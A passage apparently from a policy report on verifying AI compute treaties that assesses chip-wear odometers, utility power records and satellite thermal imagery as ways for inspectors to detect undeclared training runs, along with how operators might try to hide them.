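Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, review the causes. In bias temperature instability (BTI), a voltage on the gate traps electric charge in the insulating layer and breaks chemical bonds at its edge. The shift in threshold voltage follows a power law in time:

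ΔV = B × V^Γ × e^(−E/kT) × t^n

Here V is the gate voltage, T the absolute temperature, t the time under voltage and k Boltzmann's constant. B, Γ and the energy barrier E depend on how the manufacturer makes the chip. The exponent n usually lies between about 0.15 and 0.25, and Babu and colleagues give 0.17. Because n is so small, most of the damage comes early. When the voltage is removed, some of the trapped charge escapes and the threshold partly recovers.

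The shift also depends only weakly on the fraction of time a transistor spends under voltage. In the model that Babu and colleagues present, the shift is proportional to that fraction raised to the power 0.35, so halving the time under voltage reduces the shift by only about a fifth.

Hot-carrier injection happens when a transistor switches. The field along the channel accelerates electrons, and a few gain enough energy to enter the insulating layer and damage it. The damage depends on voltage and on how often the transistor switches. It also grows as a power law in time, but with an exponent of 0.3 to 0.7, so it slows down less with age.

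Electromigration is the movement of metal atoms along the wires between transistors, caused by the current. It leaves gaps that raise a wire's resistance and can eventually break it. Black's equation gives the average time until a wire fails as (A/J^m) × e^(E/kT), where A is a constant for the wire, J is the current density, m is 1 to 2 for copper, E is the activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Doubling the current density cuts the expected life by half to three quarters. Inspectors can learn little from the equation, because it predicts failures and most wires will not have failed by the time of an inspection.

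### On-chip odometers

Engineers measure ageing with ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The loop never settles, so it oscillates, and its frequency falls as its transistors slow down. Temperature and supply voltage also change the frequency, so an odometer compares two identical rings placed side by side. One ages whenever the chip is on, while the other stays off except during measurements.

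*Silicon odometer* (2007) describes the first chip of this kind, made on a 130 nm process (smaller numbers mean newer generations). It measured the beat frequency, which is the difference between the two rings' frequencies, and could resolve changes 50 times smaller than earlier methods could. *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* presents a later 65 nm version, in which one ring aged from both BTI and hot carriers and another from BTI alone.

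IBM then put odometers into a commercial product. *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) reports weekly readings from the 45 nm chips in z196 servers at customer sites. Each odometer measured 40 by 60 micrometers, and its reference ring would run for a total of only 0.26 seconds in ten years. Fifty successive readings of the ratio between the two rings had a standard deviation of 0.015%. Without the reference ring, a 10 mV change in supply voltage would have shifted the frequency reading by about 1%.

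Over 500 days, one server slowed according to a power law with an exponent of 0.174. It ran about 13 °C hotter than a second server, at a voltage 80 mV higher, and aged faster. The odometers could not separate BTI from hot-carrier damage, though the effect of temperature suggested that BTI dominated. Lu and Jenkins did not know how worn the chips were at the start, because IBM had stressed and tested them before installation. They warn that many different exponents can fit such data.

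Another kind of odometer counts use digitally. In *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014) proposed one sensor based on ring oscillators and another that stores usage time in antifuses. An antifuse is a tiny open link that a voltage pulse permanently closes, so the count can only go up.

### Detecting recycled chips

Much of this research aims to protect buyers from fraudsters who remove old chips from circuit boards and sell them as new. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for chips without an odometer. It uses static memory (SRAM), in which each cell consists of two inverters that keep each other's output stable. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which side has the lower threshold. Software often keeps the same value in a cell for long periods, which ages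 one side more than the other and changes the value the cell starts with.

One study used 18 new microcontrollers as a baseline and aged chips artificially with heat and high voltage. Its test correctly classified 72.9% of chips with five months' use and 84.1% of chips with five years' use. Knowing the software raised these figures to 82.8% and 92.0%. Accuracy rose by only about ten percentage points with twelve times as much use, because most of the measurable change came in the first three to four months.

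Manufacturing differences are the other main source of error. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) attributes the low accuracy of one two-ring design to them, since two rings meant to be identical always differ slightly. An earlier reading from the same chip would remove much of this error, but a buyer rarely has one.

A buyer also needs to know only whether a chip has been used. Treaty inspectors usually know that an accelerator has been used and want to know how much it has been used since their last visit. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) comes closer to answering that question because it estimates the amount of use, on devices that aged in real deployments.

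### What measurements exist for accelerators

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of transistor wear on a data-center GPU or TPU. *Guard* (2026), a paper on slow machines in large training clusters, lists ageing components, overheating and unstable power among the causes of lasting slowdowns. An accelerator may therefore be slow for reasons other than wear, and a worn one may still run at full speed because manufacturers leave a margin for ageing.

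The largest field study covers a different type of chip, the FPGA, whose circuits the user can rewire. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured 298 FPGAs at a particle accelerator in Germany. The chips were made in a 40 nm process and had been in service for seven years. Measurements from 100 ring oscillators on each chip showed a median slowdown of 0.050% over six months. A separate series of readings, taken every two hours, showed a slowdown of 0.064% over 280 days.

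These results fit the power law. With an exponent of 0.17, six more months on a seven-year-old chip should increase its total shift by about 1.2%. If that increase is 0.050% of the frequency, the chip has slowed by roughly 4% in total. This agrees with the few percent over five to ten years that Lu and Jenkins expected.

Newer processes have had much less field testing. Lanzieri and colleagues cite an 8,000-hour study of 16 nm FPGAs and a 144-day study of a 7 nm chip. The H100 is made on a newer process than either, so inspectors would first have to measure how it ages.

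### Twelve months or thirteen

Even with good measurements, the power law makes recent use hard to detect. With an exponent of 0.2, a thirteenth month of use, about the length of a 10^26 FLOP run at the reference facility, increases the shift by only 1.6%, since (13/12)^0.2 ≈ 1.016. The first month causes 61% of the first year's shift.

| Use before the extra month | Added wear, exponent 0.2 (BTI) | Added wear, exponent 0.5 (hot carriers) |
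|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 41% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 36 months | 0.55% | 1.4% |
| 96 months | 0.21% | 0.52% |

Chips in the last row are still in use. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* reports that Google runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at 100% utilization.

If an accelerator has slowed by 2% after a year, the extra month slows it by a further 0.03%. An odometer as precise as IBM's could barely detect this from two readings, though repeating each reading many times could improve the precision. But the month's effect also depends on the operating conditions. If the energy barrier is 0.1 eV, a month at 73 °C ages the chip about as much as two months at 60 °C. An operator that trained for a month could therefore attribute the ageing to poor cooling.

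Inspectors with only one reading are less able to tell extra use from higher temperature. If the accelerator ran on average 1.5 °C hotter during the year than they assume, the result looks the same as an extra month of use.

A smaller run leaves almost no measurable wear. A 10^24 FLOP run takes the reference facility less than seven hours. That would increase the wear on a year-old accelerator by less than 0.02%, or 0.0004% of its frequency.

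Frequent readings help, at least under steady conditions. Lanzieri and colleagues trained forecasting models on their two-hourly readings and could predict an oscillator's trend 60 days ahead with an error of around 0.002%, so a deviation of 0.03% would be obvious. But their FPGAs did much the same work day after day, whereas the load on an inference service varies with customer demand. Inspectors who had readings from every two hours would also have a dated record, and would hardly need to infer use from wear.

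### Training and permitted inference

Telling training from inference by wear is harder still. Both run the same arithmetic circuits, so a month of training leaves the same kind of wear as a somewhat longer or shorter period of inference, depending on temperature and voltage.

The pattern of wear across a chip may be more useful. Lanzieri and colleagues found that the most degraded areas of their FPGAs matched the busiest circuits, such as those that communicate with external memory. Large-scale training keeps an accelerator's arithmetic circuits and network links busy, while generating text puts more of the load on its memory. In principle, odometers beside each type of circuit could detect the difference. But reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, and permitted services vary widely, so the wear patterns from training and permitted use would overlap.

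In *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues propose comparing BTI with hot-carrier damage. The two respond differently to time and voltage, so a pair of ring oscillators could show both how long a chip ran and under what conditions. The two types of damage behaved differently on their 28 nm test chip, though perhaps not differently enough for accurate estimates. The comparison might distinguish an accelerator that sat idle with the power on from one that was heavily used, but it would not identify what the accelerator was used for.

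### Averaging over thousands of chips

At a large site, inspectors can measure many chips and average out errors that vary randomly from chip to chip. Some of this randomness is physical. *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* (2014) shows that recovery varies strongly between transistors and that permanent damage also builds up at random.

Errors that all the chips share do not average out. If each of N chips has a random error r and all have a common error s, the error of their average is

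√(s² + r²/N)

With a random error of r = 0.3% per accelerator, the 0.03% change from an extra month of use is undetectable on one accelerator. Averaging over 10,000 accelerators reduces the random error to 0.003%, a tenth of the signal. But if a warm summer or a firmware update that changes the voltage adds a common error of 0.1%, the average is off by 0.1%, about three times the signal, however many accelerators the inspectors measure. Shared conditions affect whole sites. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput during the training of Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

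Inspectors can cancel some shared errors by comparing groups of chips within a site. If the operator declares that 30,000 chips were off all quarter, those chips should have aged less than their neighbors under the same cooling system. A training run that used the whole site would leave no comparison group, unless inspectors had earlier sealed some chips in place and kept them off.

### Baselines, replacements and heat

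All of these comparisons need a reading from each accelerator at installation. In the study by Lanzieri and colleagues, when the facility replaced one FPGA with a used one from elsewhere, the measured frequency differed by 11%, more than 200 times the slowdown from six months of use. An installation reading therefore makes a swap easy to notice, but without that reading, differences between individual chips completely hide the wear.

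*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper on monitoring training through chips, proposes that each inspection start by confirming that the chip is the one the inspectors selected. Inspectors need to examine only enough chips to catch at least one from each large run. The same sampling could limit the number of chips whose wear must be measured, but it would not reduce the problem of replacements. *GATE* (2025) cites a study of 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, the reference facility would replace about 36,000 accelerators a year, and each replacement would need a new baseline.

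Accelerators age fastest when new, so if an operator used supposedly unused spares for a secret run, the wear would be much easier to see than on year-old machines. Tests for recycled chips address the same question of whether a chip has been used at all, and answering it is probably the best use of wear under an agreement.

Wear is harder to erase than a log, but it is partly reversible. In experiments by Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues, 36 hours of rest at room temperature removed 11% to 19% of the slowdown caused by brief, severe stress. Rest would probably remove much less after a year of normal use, but even a tenth as much could hide the extra month. Strong heat removed nearly all of the slowdown. The bare test chips could withstand this heat, but it would probably ruin a complete accelerator, whose solder and memory tolerate far less.

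One proposal is to add a second pair of rings that the manufacturer deliberately wears out before sale. If someone heated the chip to reverse its ageing, this pair would recover far more than it could from rest alone, which would expose the attempt.

### An odometer for future accelerators

Williams and colleagues note that the vast majority of chips contain no ageing sensor. Manufacturers could add one cheaply, since IBM's took up less than a hundredth of a square millimeter. They could measure the baseline at the factory and give it to the Verifier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI chips could also issue digital certificates stating how many hours they have been active.

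Antifuses would avoid the difficulty with old chips, because the same amount of use would add as much to the count in the thirteenth month as in the first. If an accelerator closed one antifuse for every hour of heavy use, it would need 43,800 of them for five years, equivalent to about 5.5 kB of memory. A 29-day run would close 696. Unlike the energy total in current NVIDIA accelerators, this count would survive a driver reload. Inspectors could use it to tell how many hours of heavy use occurred between their visits, but not when in that period they occurred or what the work was.

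Such counters would help little in the first years of an agreement, because they cannot be added to accelerators already in service. Ansari recommends the existing performance counters as a stopgap only for domestic rules, where providers cooperate.

An operator with physical access might also be able to stop the count without reversing it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that a well-resourced Prover can defeat a chip's own security mechanisms. But the transistors would continue to age, so a year's wear on an accelerator with only a few hundred recorded hours would show that the count was false. Measurements of wear are precise enough for that comparison, though they cannot show what happened in a particular month.

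## Electricity meters and grid records

Electricity use leaves dated records, some of them held by outside companies, whereas wear on a chip is undated and stays on the operator's premises. A 29-day run at the reference facility uses 140 MW × 24 hours × 29 days, or about 97,000 MWh, which someone has to generate, deliver and usually bill for. Koopmanschap and Barten found power monitoring in five of the eight treaty proposals they compared, and they class it as a way of finding hidden data centers. Inspectors at a known site need the same records for the harder task of working out what the machines were doing.

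### Who records the power

Power for a large data center leaves the transmission grid at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes the revenue meter, which the utility uses for billing, and reaches the servers through power units in each rack. Inside the building, a management system that controls cooling and other equipment usually logs power too.

| Where | Who keeps the record | Typical interval | How long it lasts |
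|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission grid | Grid operator | An hour or less | 3 years for daily logs (US) |
| Substation | Utility | Seconds to minutes | 3 years for logs (US) |
| Revenue meter | Utility | 15 minutes to an hour | 1 year (US), 2 years (EU) |
| Building management system | Data center operator | Minutes | Operator decides |
| Rack power unit | Data center operator | Seconds to minutes | Operator decides |

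eCFR's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees*, the online text of the federal rules, gives the American retention periods. Utilities under federal jurisdiction must keep substation logs and system operators' daily logs for three years, but records from demand meters, which measure a customer's peak use, for only one. They must keep monthly revenue summaries for five years, but these give totals for whole classes of customers. A utility that loses records early must file a certified list of them within 90 days of discovering the loss, so even a suspicious loss would leave a record. Regional grid operators hold further data. PJM's *Power Meter* describes the hourly readings that owners of power lines and generators submit to PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States.

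In Denmark, Energinet's *Forskrift D1* (2021) sets out how the grid operator uses 15-minute and hourly readings for settlement. The EU's 2019 electricity directive gives customers with smart meters access to detailed readings for at least the previous 24 months and to totals for three years, or since their contract began if that is more recent.

In China, the grid company controls most metering records. Under a 2025 consultation draft of the national metering and settlement rules, *电力市场计量结算基本规则*, it supplies the meter, reads it remotely and sends the power exchange customers' monthly totals, plus data by time of day where a spot market operates. The final version took effect on October 1, 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Two Authorities Issue the Basic Rules for Electricity Market Metering and Settlement* (2025). The draft gives no retention period, but it allows bills up to 12 months old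 to be corrected, which would be difficult without the readings. China's disclosure rules for the electricity market, *电力市场信息披露基本规则*, require disclosed information to stay available for at least two years, but that information need not include individual customers' readings.

Ordinary meter readings therefore usually outlast a quarterly inspection interval, and often a yearly one. Few other traces in a data center last as long unless someone deliberately preserves them.

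### What 97,000 MWh looks like on a bill

How clearly the run shows up on a bill depends on what the site would have done otherwise. The table compares a 30-day month with and without the 29-day run, assuming the site draws 35 MW when idle, 115 MW with a moderate customer load and 135 MW with a heavy one.

| Without the run, the site would | Month without the run | Month with the run | Increase |
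|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 25,200 MWh | 98,280 MWh | 290% |
| Serve a moderate load | 82,800 MWh | 100,200 MWh | 21% |
| Serve a heavy load | 97,200 MWh | 100,680 MWh | 3.6% |

If the operator declared the site idle, the bill alone proves that the declaration was false. If the operator said the site was busy serving customers, a 3.6% increase means little, because extra cooling in a hot month could cause it. A 21% increase needs an explanation, but growth in the service would be a believable one.

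Large customers often pay for their highest demand in the month as well as for energy, so their bills can reveal much shorter runs. A 10^24 FLOP run takes under seven hours and would add only 3% to an idle month's energy use, but it would raise the month's peak from 35 MW to 140 MW. At a busy site, the peak would hardly change.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power data alone set only a weak limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place.

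### Readings every 15 minutes

A meter that reports every 15 minutes produces 2,880 readings in a 30-day month. The seven-hour run at an idle site appears as a block of about 28 timestamped readings at four times the usual level. Inspectors can compare that block with the job scheduler's records and staff rosters.

At a busy site, inspectors can look at how power use varies over time. Demand for an AI service usually rises and falls with its customers' day, while a training run draws nearly constant power day and night, apart from drops when hardware fails and the job restarts. A month of flat readings would therefore cast doubt on a declaration that the site was serving customers. It would not prove that training took place, because operators often fill quiet hours with permitted work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents.

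The start of a run can also be visible, because many idle accelerators may begin work at once and cause a jump in power. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably disguise this with a small loss of performance, for example by adding servers to the job gradually.

### The rhythm that slow meters average away

The most distinctive feature of training is a much faster swing in the whole site's power, about once a second. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's experience with Llama 3.1, whose training changed the data center's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. In July, its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) described significant oscillations from computing sites that occur within seconds and threaten reliability.

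A billing meter cannot show these swings because it averages over too long a period. If each reading is an average over τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times a second shrinks by the factor

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a site's power draw swings up and down once a second, averaging it over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it. Averaging over 15 minutes shrinks a swing at about this rate to at most 1/2,800 of its size. At a site that draws 140 MW, a 30 MW swing would become a change of less than 11 kW.

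Kimpson and colleagues worked out that a meter at the edge of the site must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, their detection rate fell to 33%. The rhythm in the power draw drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their method cuts the record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in every piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. In their simulations, training produced this pattern and inference did not.

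They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, but only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration worked well. Its strongest form hid the training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small-scale test, this tactic also required 93% more computation to reach the same result. At the reference facility, a 29-day run would then take about 56 days, which gives inspectors more time to arrive. This estimate may not hold for large models, since the test model had only 30 million parameters.

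The same analysis works on stored readings. Two four-byte readings a second add up to about 250 MB a year, so storage costs are no reason to delete them.

Grid companies already own recorders that are fast enough, which they use to investigate disturbances. Gehringer, writing for the equipment maker NovaTech, describes one that measures total power 30 times a second and says NERC's standard requires ten days of continuous data. For solar, wind and battery plants, the requirement is 20 calendar days, according to slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (2024). Fault recorders are faster. NERC's *PRC-002-3*, an earlier version of the standard, requires them to take at least 16 samples in each cycle of the alternating current. But they need to save only a few cycles around a fault, and ordinary training would not normally trigger them.

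Storing data for ten days is too short for most inspection schedules. If a 29-day run starts at a random time, ten days of stored data raise the chance that a quarterly visit finds the run or its recording from 32% to 43%. An operator that starts the run the day after a visit avoids detection, because the recorder will have overwritten the last of the run's data about 50 days before the inspectors return. Storing data for 90 days would close this gap.

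American grid companies may soon have more such recorders beside data centers. In May, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert to the industry, urged them to record computing sites continuously at low resolution and at higher resolution during disturbances. It also advised grid planners to ask what each site is for, including its shares of AI training and inference, and to review any site whose use changes significantly. Companies had to report on their progress by August 3, but the alert does not require them to follow its recommendations. They would also set the sampling rate and retention period separately for each site, and for inspectors, whether records are kept for ten days or a year matters far more than the quality of the recorder.

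### Kimpson's recordings from a single accelerator

A meter at the edge of the site measures the combined electricity use of all the machines. Sensors nearer the accelerators can reveal more, but inspectors need many more of them. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, while measuring every chip precisely may require changes to the server design.

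In November 2026, Tom Kimpson tested the close-up approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a current probe around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran inference, trained a small model or did other work. He then fitted a detection model only to recordings of the permitted work, idling and inference, and the model flagged any five-second window that looked different.

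The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those in which Kimpson had disguised the training in one of five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The method works only if the reference recordings contain nothing but permitted work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the model what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 in the second set, the threshold rose enough that the model missed every window of a training run that shared a chip with inference. The model raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem. Testing it on undisguised training would not have exposed the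 fault either, because it still caught nearly all such training.

An innocent mistake could have the same effect. Kimpson left idling and part of the inference work out of the first set but kept idling in the second, and the model missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. He recommends that inspectors be present when the reference recording is made, then test the detector with examples that closely resemble the work they fear is hidden.

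An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector gave similar scores to training and to work unrelated to AI, and it flagged a run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. The experiment covered one chip and one model with 168 million parameters. A commercial site might serve dozens of models, and inspectors would need reference recordings for all of them.

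For retrospective inspections, someone must have fitted the sensors before the run and kept their data. Archived 15-minute readings are too coarse to reconstruct a once-a-second rhythm, let alone the fine detail of a chip's current. Keeping every chip-level reading is hardly practical. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second, which at two bytes each comes to 35 GB per accelerator per day, or around 310,000 TB for 100,000 accelerators over 90 days. Inspectors could instead store only the 25 numbers that the detector calculates from each five-second window, which would take about 16 TB, or keep the full signal for a random sample of accelerators.

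Stored data would have one advantage over live monitoring, because inspectors could make the reference recordings themselves during a visit, while observing the operator's software, and then compare them with the archive from previous months. But the signal changes from day to day. In one of Kimpson's checks, a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of inference on other days, so inspectors would need to spread their recordings over several sessions.

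### When the state controls the utility

Utility records are useful against a company because the company cannot edit them, but a state under inspection may own the utility. China's main grid companies are state-owned, and they install and read the meters. China's *能源计量监督管理办法* (国家质检总局, 2010) forbids energy users to forge or alter metering data, but the state enforces that rule and could exempt a secret project. Records from a private utility are more reliable, though the utility may also have to obey the state.

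To hide the run from the grid records, the utility would have to make the revenue meter, the bill, the substation logs and the settlement data agree. The region's energy balance would probably not reveal the run, because in a region that uses 20,000 MW, the reference facility accounts for 0.7% of demand, which is less than power lines normally lose as heat. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting it at the substation, where the site may be the largest customer. They could compare the power entering the transformers with the power the utility billed.

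Kimpson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the Verifier owns the meter and has sealed it against tampering. Such a meter would not be expensive, but it can record only the electricity that passes through it.

### Gas turbines, private lines and batteries

If a data center generates electricity from gas on site, the utility's meter shows only the power it buys from the grid. A site with no grid connection has no utility meter. In its alert, NERC calls generation beside computing sites a significant way these sites now use the grid, and advises planners to collect details of it.

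Generating power from gas on site also creates fuel records. Turbines that are 38% efficient would burn about 256,000 MWh of gas to generate the 97,000 MWh for the run. That is about 25 million cubic meters, enough to fill around 30 tanker trucks with liquefied gas every day of the run. The site would therefore almost certainly need a pipeline, and a pipeline company would meter the gas. eCFR's *Schedule of Records and Periods of Retention* for American natural gas companies covers demand-meter records and billing data, much like the one for electric utilities. In China, *电力企业信息报送规定* requires power-generating companies to report the fuel they buy, burn and hold in stock, though a data center that generates power only for itself might not count as a power-generating company.

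Emissions records may last even longer. The run would release about 52,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EU's emissions trading system covers plants with more than 20 MW of fuel input, and the reference facility's turbines would need nearly 370 MW. Operators of such plants must have their annual emissions reports independently verified and keep the supporting data for ten years. Turbine manufacturers may also have records, because they schedule maintenance by operating hours and number of starts, and often monitor their machines remotely. A foreign manufacturer's copy would be outside the inspected state's control, though the state could cut the data connection.

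Monthly fuel totals for on-site turbines measure the energy supply, but like monthly electricity bills, they cannot distinguish training from a month of heavy inference. To see the changes in power use typical of training, inspectors would need a meter that takes frequent readings on the cables between the turbines and the computer halls.

A private line from a nearby power plant also bypasses the utility's revenue meter, but inspectors could compare the plant's output with what it delivered to the public grid. American utilities must keep generation and output logs for three years. A 140 MW gap would be easy to see at a plant that produces 1,000 MW. If the data center's owner also owns the plant, however, it may control both figures.

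Batteries can hide the rhythm of training without changing the energy total much. A battery that discharges during each burst of computation and recharges during each pause would make the load look flat from outside. To smooth a 30 MW swing for half a second, the battery needs to deliver only about 4 kWh, but at very high power, and it must withstand tens of thousands of cycles a day. Kimpson and colleagues note that this does not slow training, but the operator has to pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in every cycle.

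An operator may also have an innocent reason to install such a battery, since smoother loads are easier on the grid. Inspectors could put a meter between the battery and the accelerators, where the swings remain. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too, and inspectors would need hundreds or thousands of them instead of a few.

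## Archived satellite and thermal images

An operator can keep a training run off the utility's meter by generating its own power, but nearly all of the 140 MW that the reference facility draws still leaves the site as heat. Fans and cooling towers release this heat outdoors, where satellites can photograph the equipment and measure its temperature. Foreign governments and companies hold many of these images, so the inspected party cannot delete or edit them as it could its own logs.

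Inspectors can also search archived images for something that nobody was looking for when the satellite passed. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Texas. Its satellite probably took the image in 2023, before failing in December of that year, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An archived image can persist practically forever, but it exists only if a satellite photographed the site during the training run and clouds did not block the view.

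### What the archives contain

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, much as an ordinary camera does. Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they also work at night.

| Source | Records | Pixel size | How often | Archive begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (EU) | Sunlight | 10–20 m | Every 5 days | 2015 |
| Planet Labs | Sunlight | About 3 m | Nearly daily | About 2017 |
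| Airbus, Vantor | Sunlight | 30–50 cm | Mostly on order | About 2000 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US) | Heat (and sunlight, at 15–30 m) | 100 m | Every 8 days between them | 2013 |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | Heat | About 70 m | Every few days, irregularly | 2018 |
| MODIS (US) | Heat (and sunlight) | 1 km | Day and night | 2000 |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | Heat | 3.5 m | On order | 2026 |

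The sharpest images are taken least regularly, because the companies mostly photograph what customers order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, weekly images of 100 data centers would cost about $5 million a year. An inspectorate could afford that, but it would have to order the images before it suspected anything.

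### Construction, equipment and running fans

Optical archives are best at dating construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image taken 18 days earlier that showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August.

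Sharper images also show equipment. Permits for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. A satellite image from October showed 12, after xAI had removed the extra ones.

Epoch AI uses such details to map the world's large AI data centers. It finds candidates through news reports, company announcements and images, then looks for rows of backup generators, a substation and outdoor cooling equipment. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

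To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans or the floor space. It converts these figures to cooling capacity using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then calculates how much power the computers can use. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5 m fans, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

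Results are usually less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a 140 MW load means between 100 and 196 MW. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for one building. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling fans.

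Permits help correct such errors. Air-quality permits in the United States often list every backup generator and its capacity, although the generators do not always match the site's full load. Epoch AI compared six estimates from different sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

These figures describe what a site could use. To tell whether it is running, analysts look for smaller signs. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan appears with colored fringes. Epoch AI noticed such fringes on some of the cooling-tower fans at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, one building there also had condensed water vapor above its towers, while another had a crane overhead and no vapor.

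Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has no timeline entry between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, a gap long enough for nine 29-day training runs. Other companies' archives may fill part of the gap, but a turning fan shows only that the building needs cooling. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts cannot determine the fan's speed from an image.

### Estimating the load from heat

Thermal images should in principle come closer to measuring how heavily a site is used. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, compared land temperatures before and after data centers opened, using MODIS data resampled to 500 m and 6,733 data points from sites outside dense cities. After opening, the land was on average 2.07 °C warmer (range 0.3 to 9.1 °C), and some warming extended 10 km away.

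The blogger Andy Masley argues that the study mostly measured new roofs and paving. If these are 20 °C hotter than grass, covering a tenth of a pixel with them raises its average temperature by 2 °C, even with the computers off. By Masley's calculation, the waste heat from a 100 MW site, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, comes to 12.5 watts per square meter. If 2% to 5% of that heat reaches the ground, the surface warms by 0.02 to 0.05 °C, or 1% to 3% of the 1.5 °C that the study reported at that distance.

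Masley could not explain why the temperature jumps when a site opens rather than during construction. The temperature then stays level, even though operators usually fill a new building with servers over months, so the jump is a poor measure of load.

Inspectors can avoid the problem of new roofs by comparing images of a finished site from two different months. They would look at the cooling equipment, which is much hotter than the land around it. Suppose its outlets are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings when the reference facility draws 140 MW, that this difference is proportional to the power, and that the outlets fill a tenth of a Landsat pixel. The table shows how much a training run would warm the outlets, using the same loads as for the electricity bill.

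| Without the run, the site would | Power without the run | Warming of the outlets | Warming of the Landsat pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 35 MW | 7.5 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Serve a moderate load | 115 MW | 1.8 °C | 0.18 °C |
| Serve a heavy load | 135 MW | 0.4 °C | 0.04 °C |

A thermal image with 3.5 m resolution would probably reveal that a supposedly idle site was running. If the site already had a steady inference load, differences in weather could easily hide the temperature change from training. That change would be even smaller if the operator normally slows the fans when the load falls, because slower airflow leaves the equipment warmer.

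Absolute temperatures need particular care. *HeatMat* (2026) compared a simulation of Detroit with a Landsat image. The patterns of heat were similar but the absolute temperatures differed, which the paper attributes to missing corrections for the atmosphere and surface materials. Inspectors could reduce this error by comparing the coolers with nearby roofs in the same image.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately satellite images measure a data center's load. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for further research. SatVu, which sells thermal images, advertises them as a way to check whether an operator's claimed capacity matches its thermal activity. Most published successes concern whether a site was running. For example, HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban refinery on April 25, 2026, two days before the government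 announced that it was refining domestic crude, according to ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia*.

Drones can get closer than satellites. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a thermal drone survey that confirmed two units at Abilene were operating. SynMax, which sells such surveys, says satellite images cannot provide this kind of confirmation. But a state can refuse permission to fly, and if nobody flew a drone during the training run, no recording exists.

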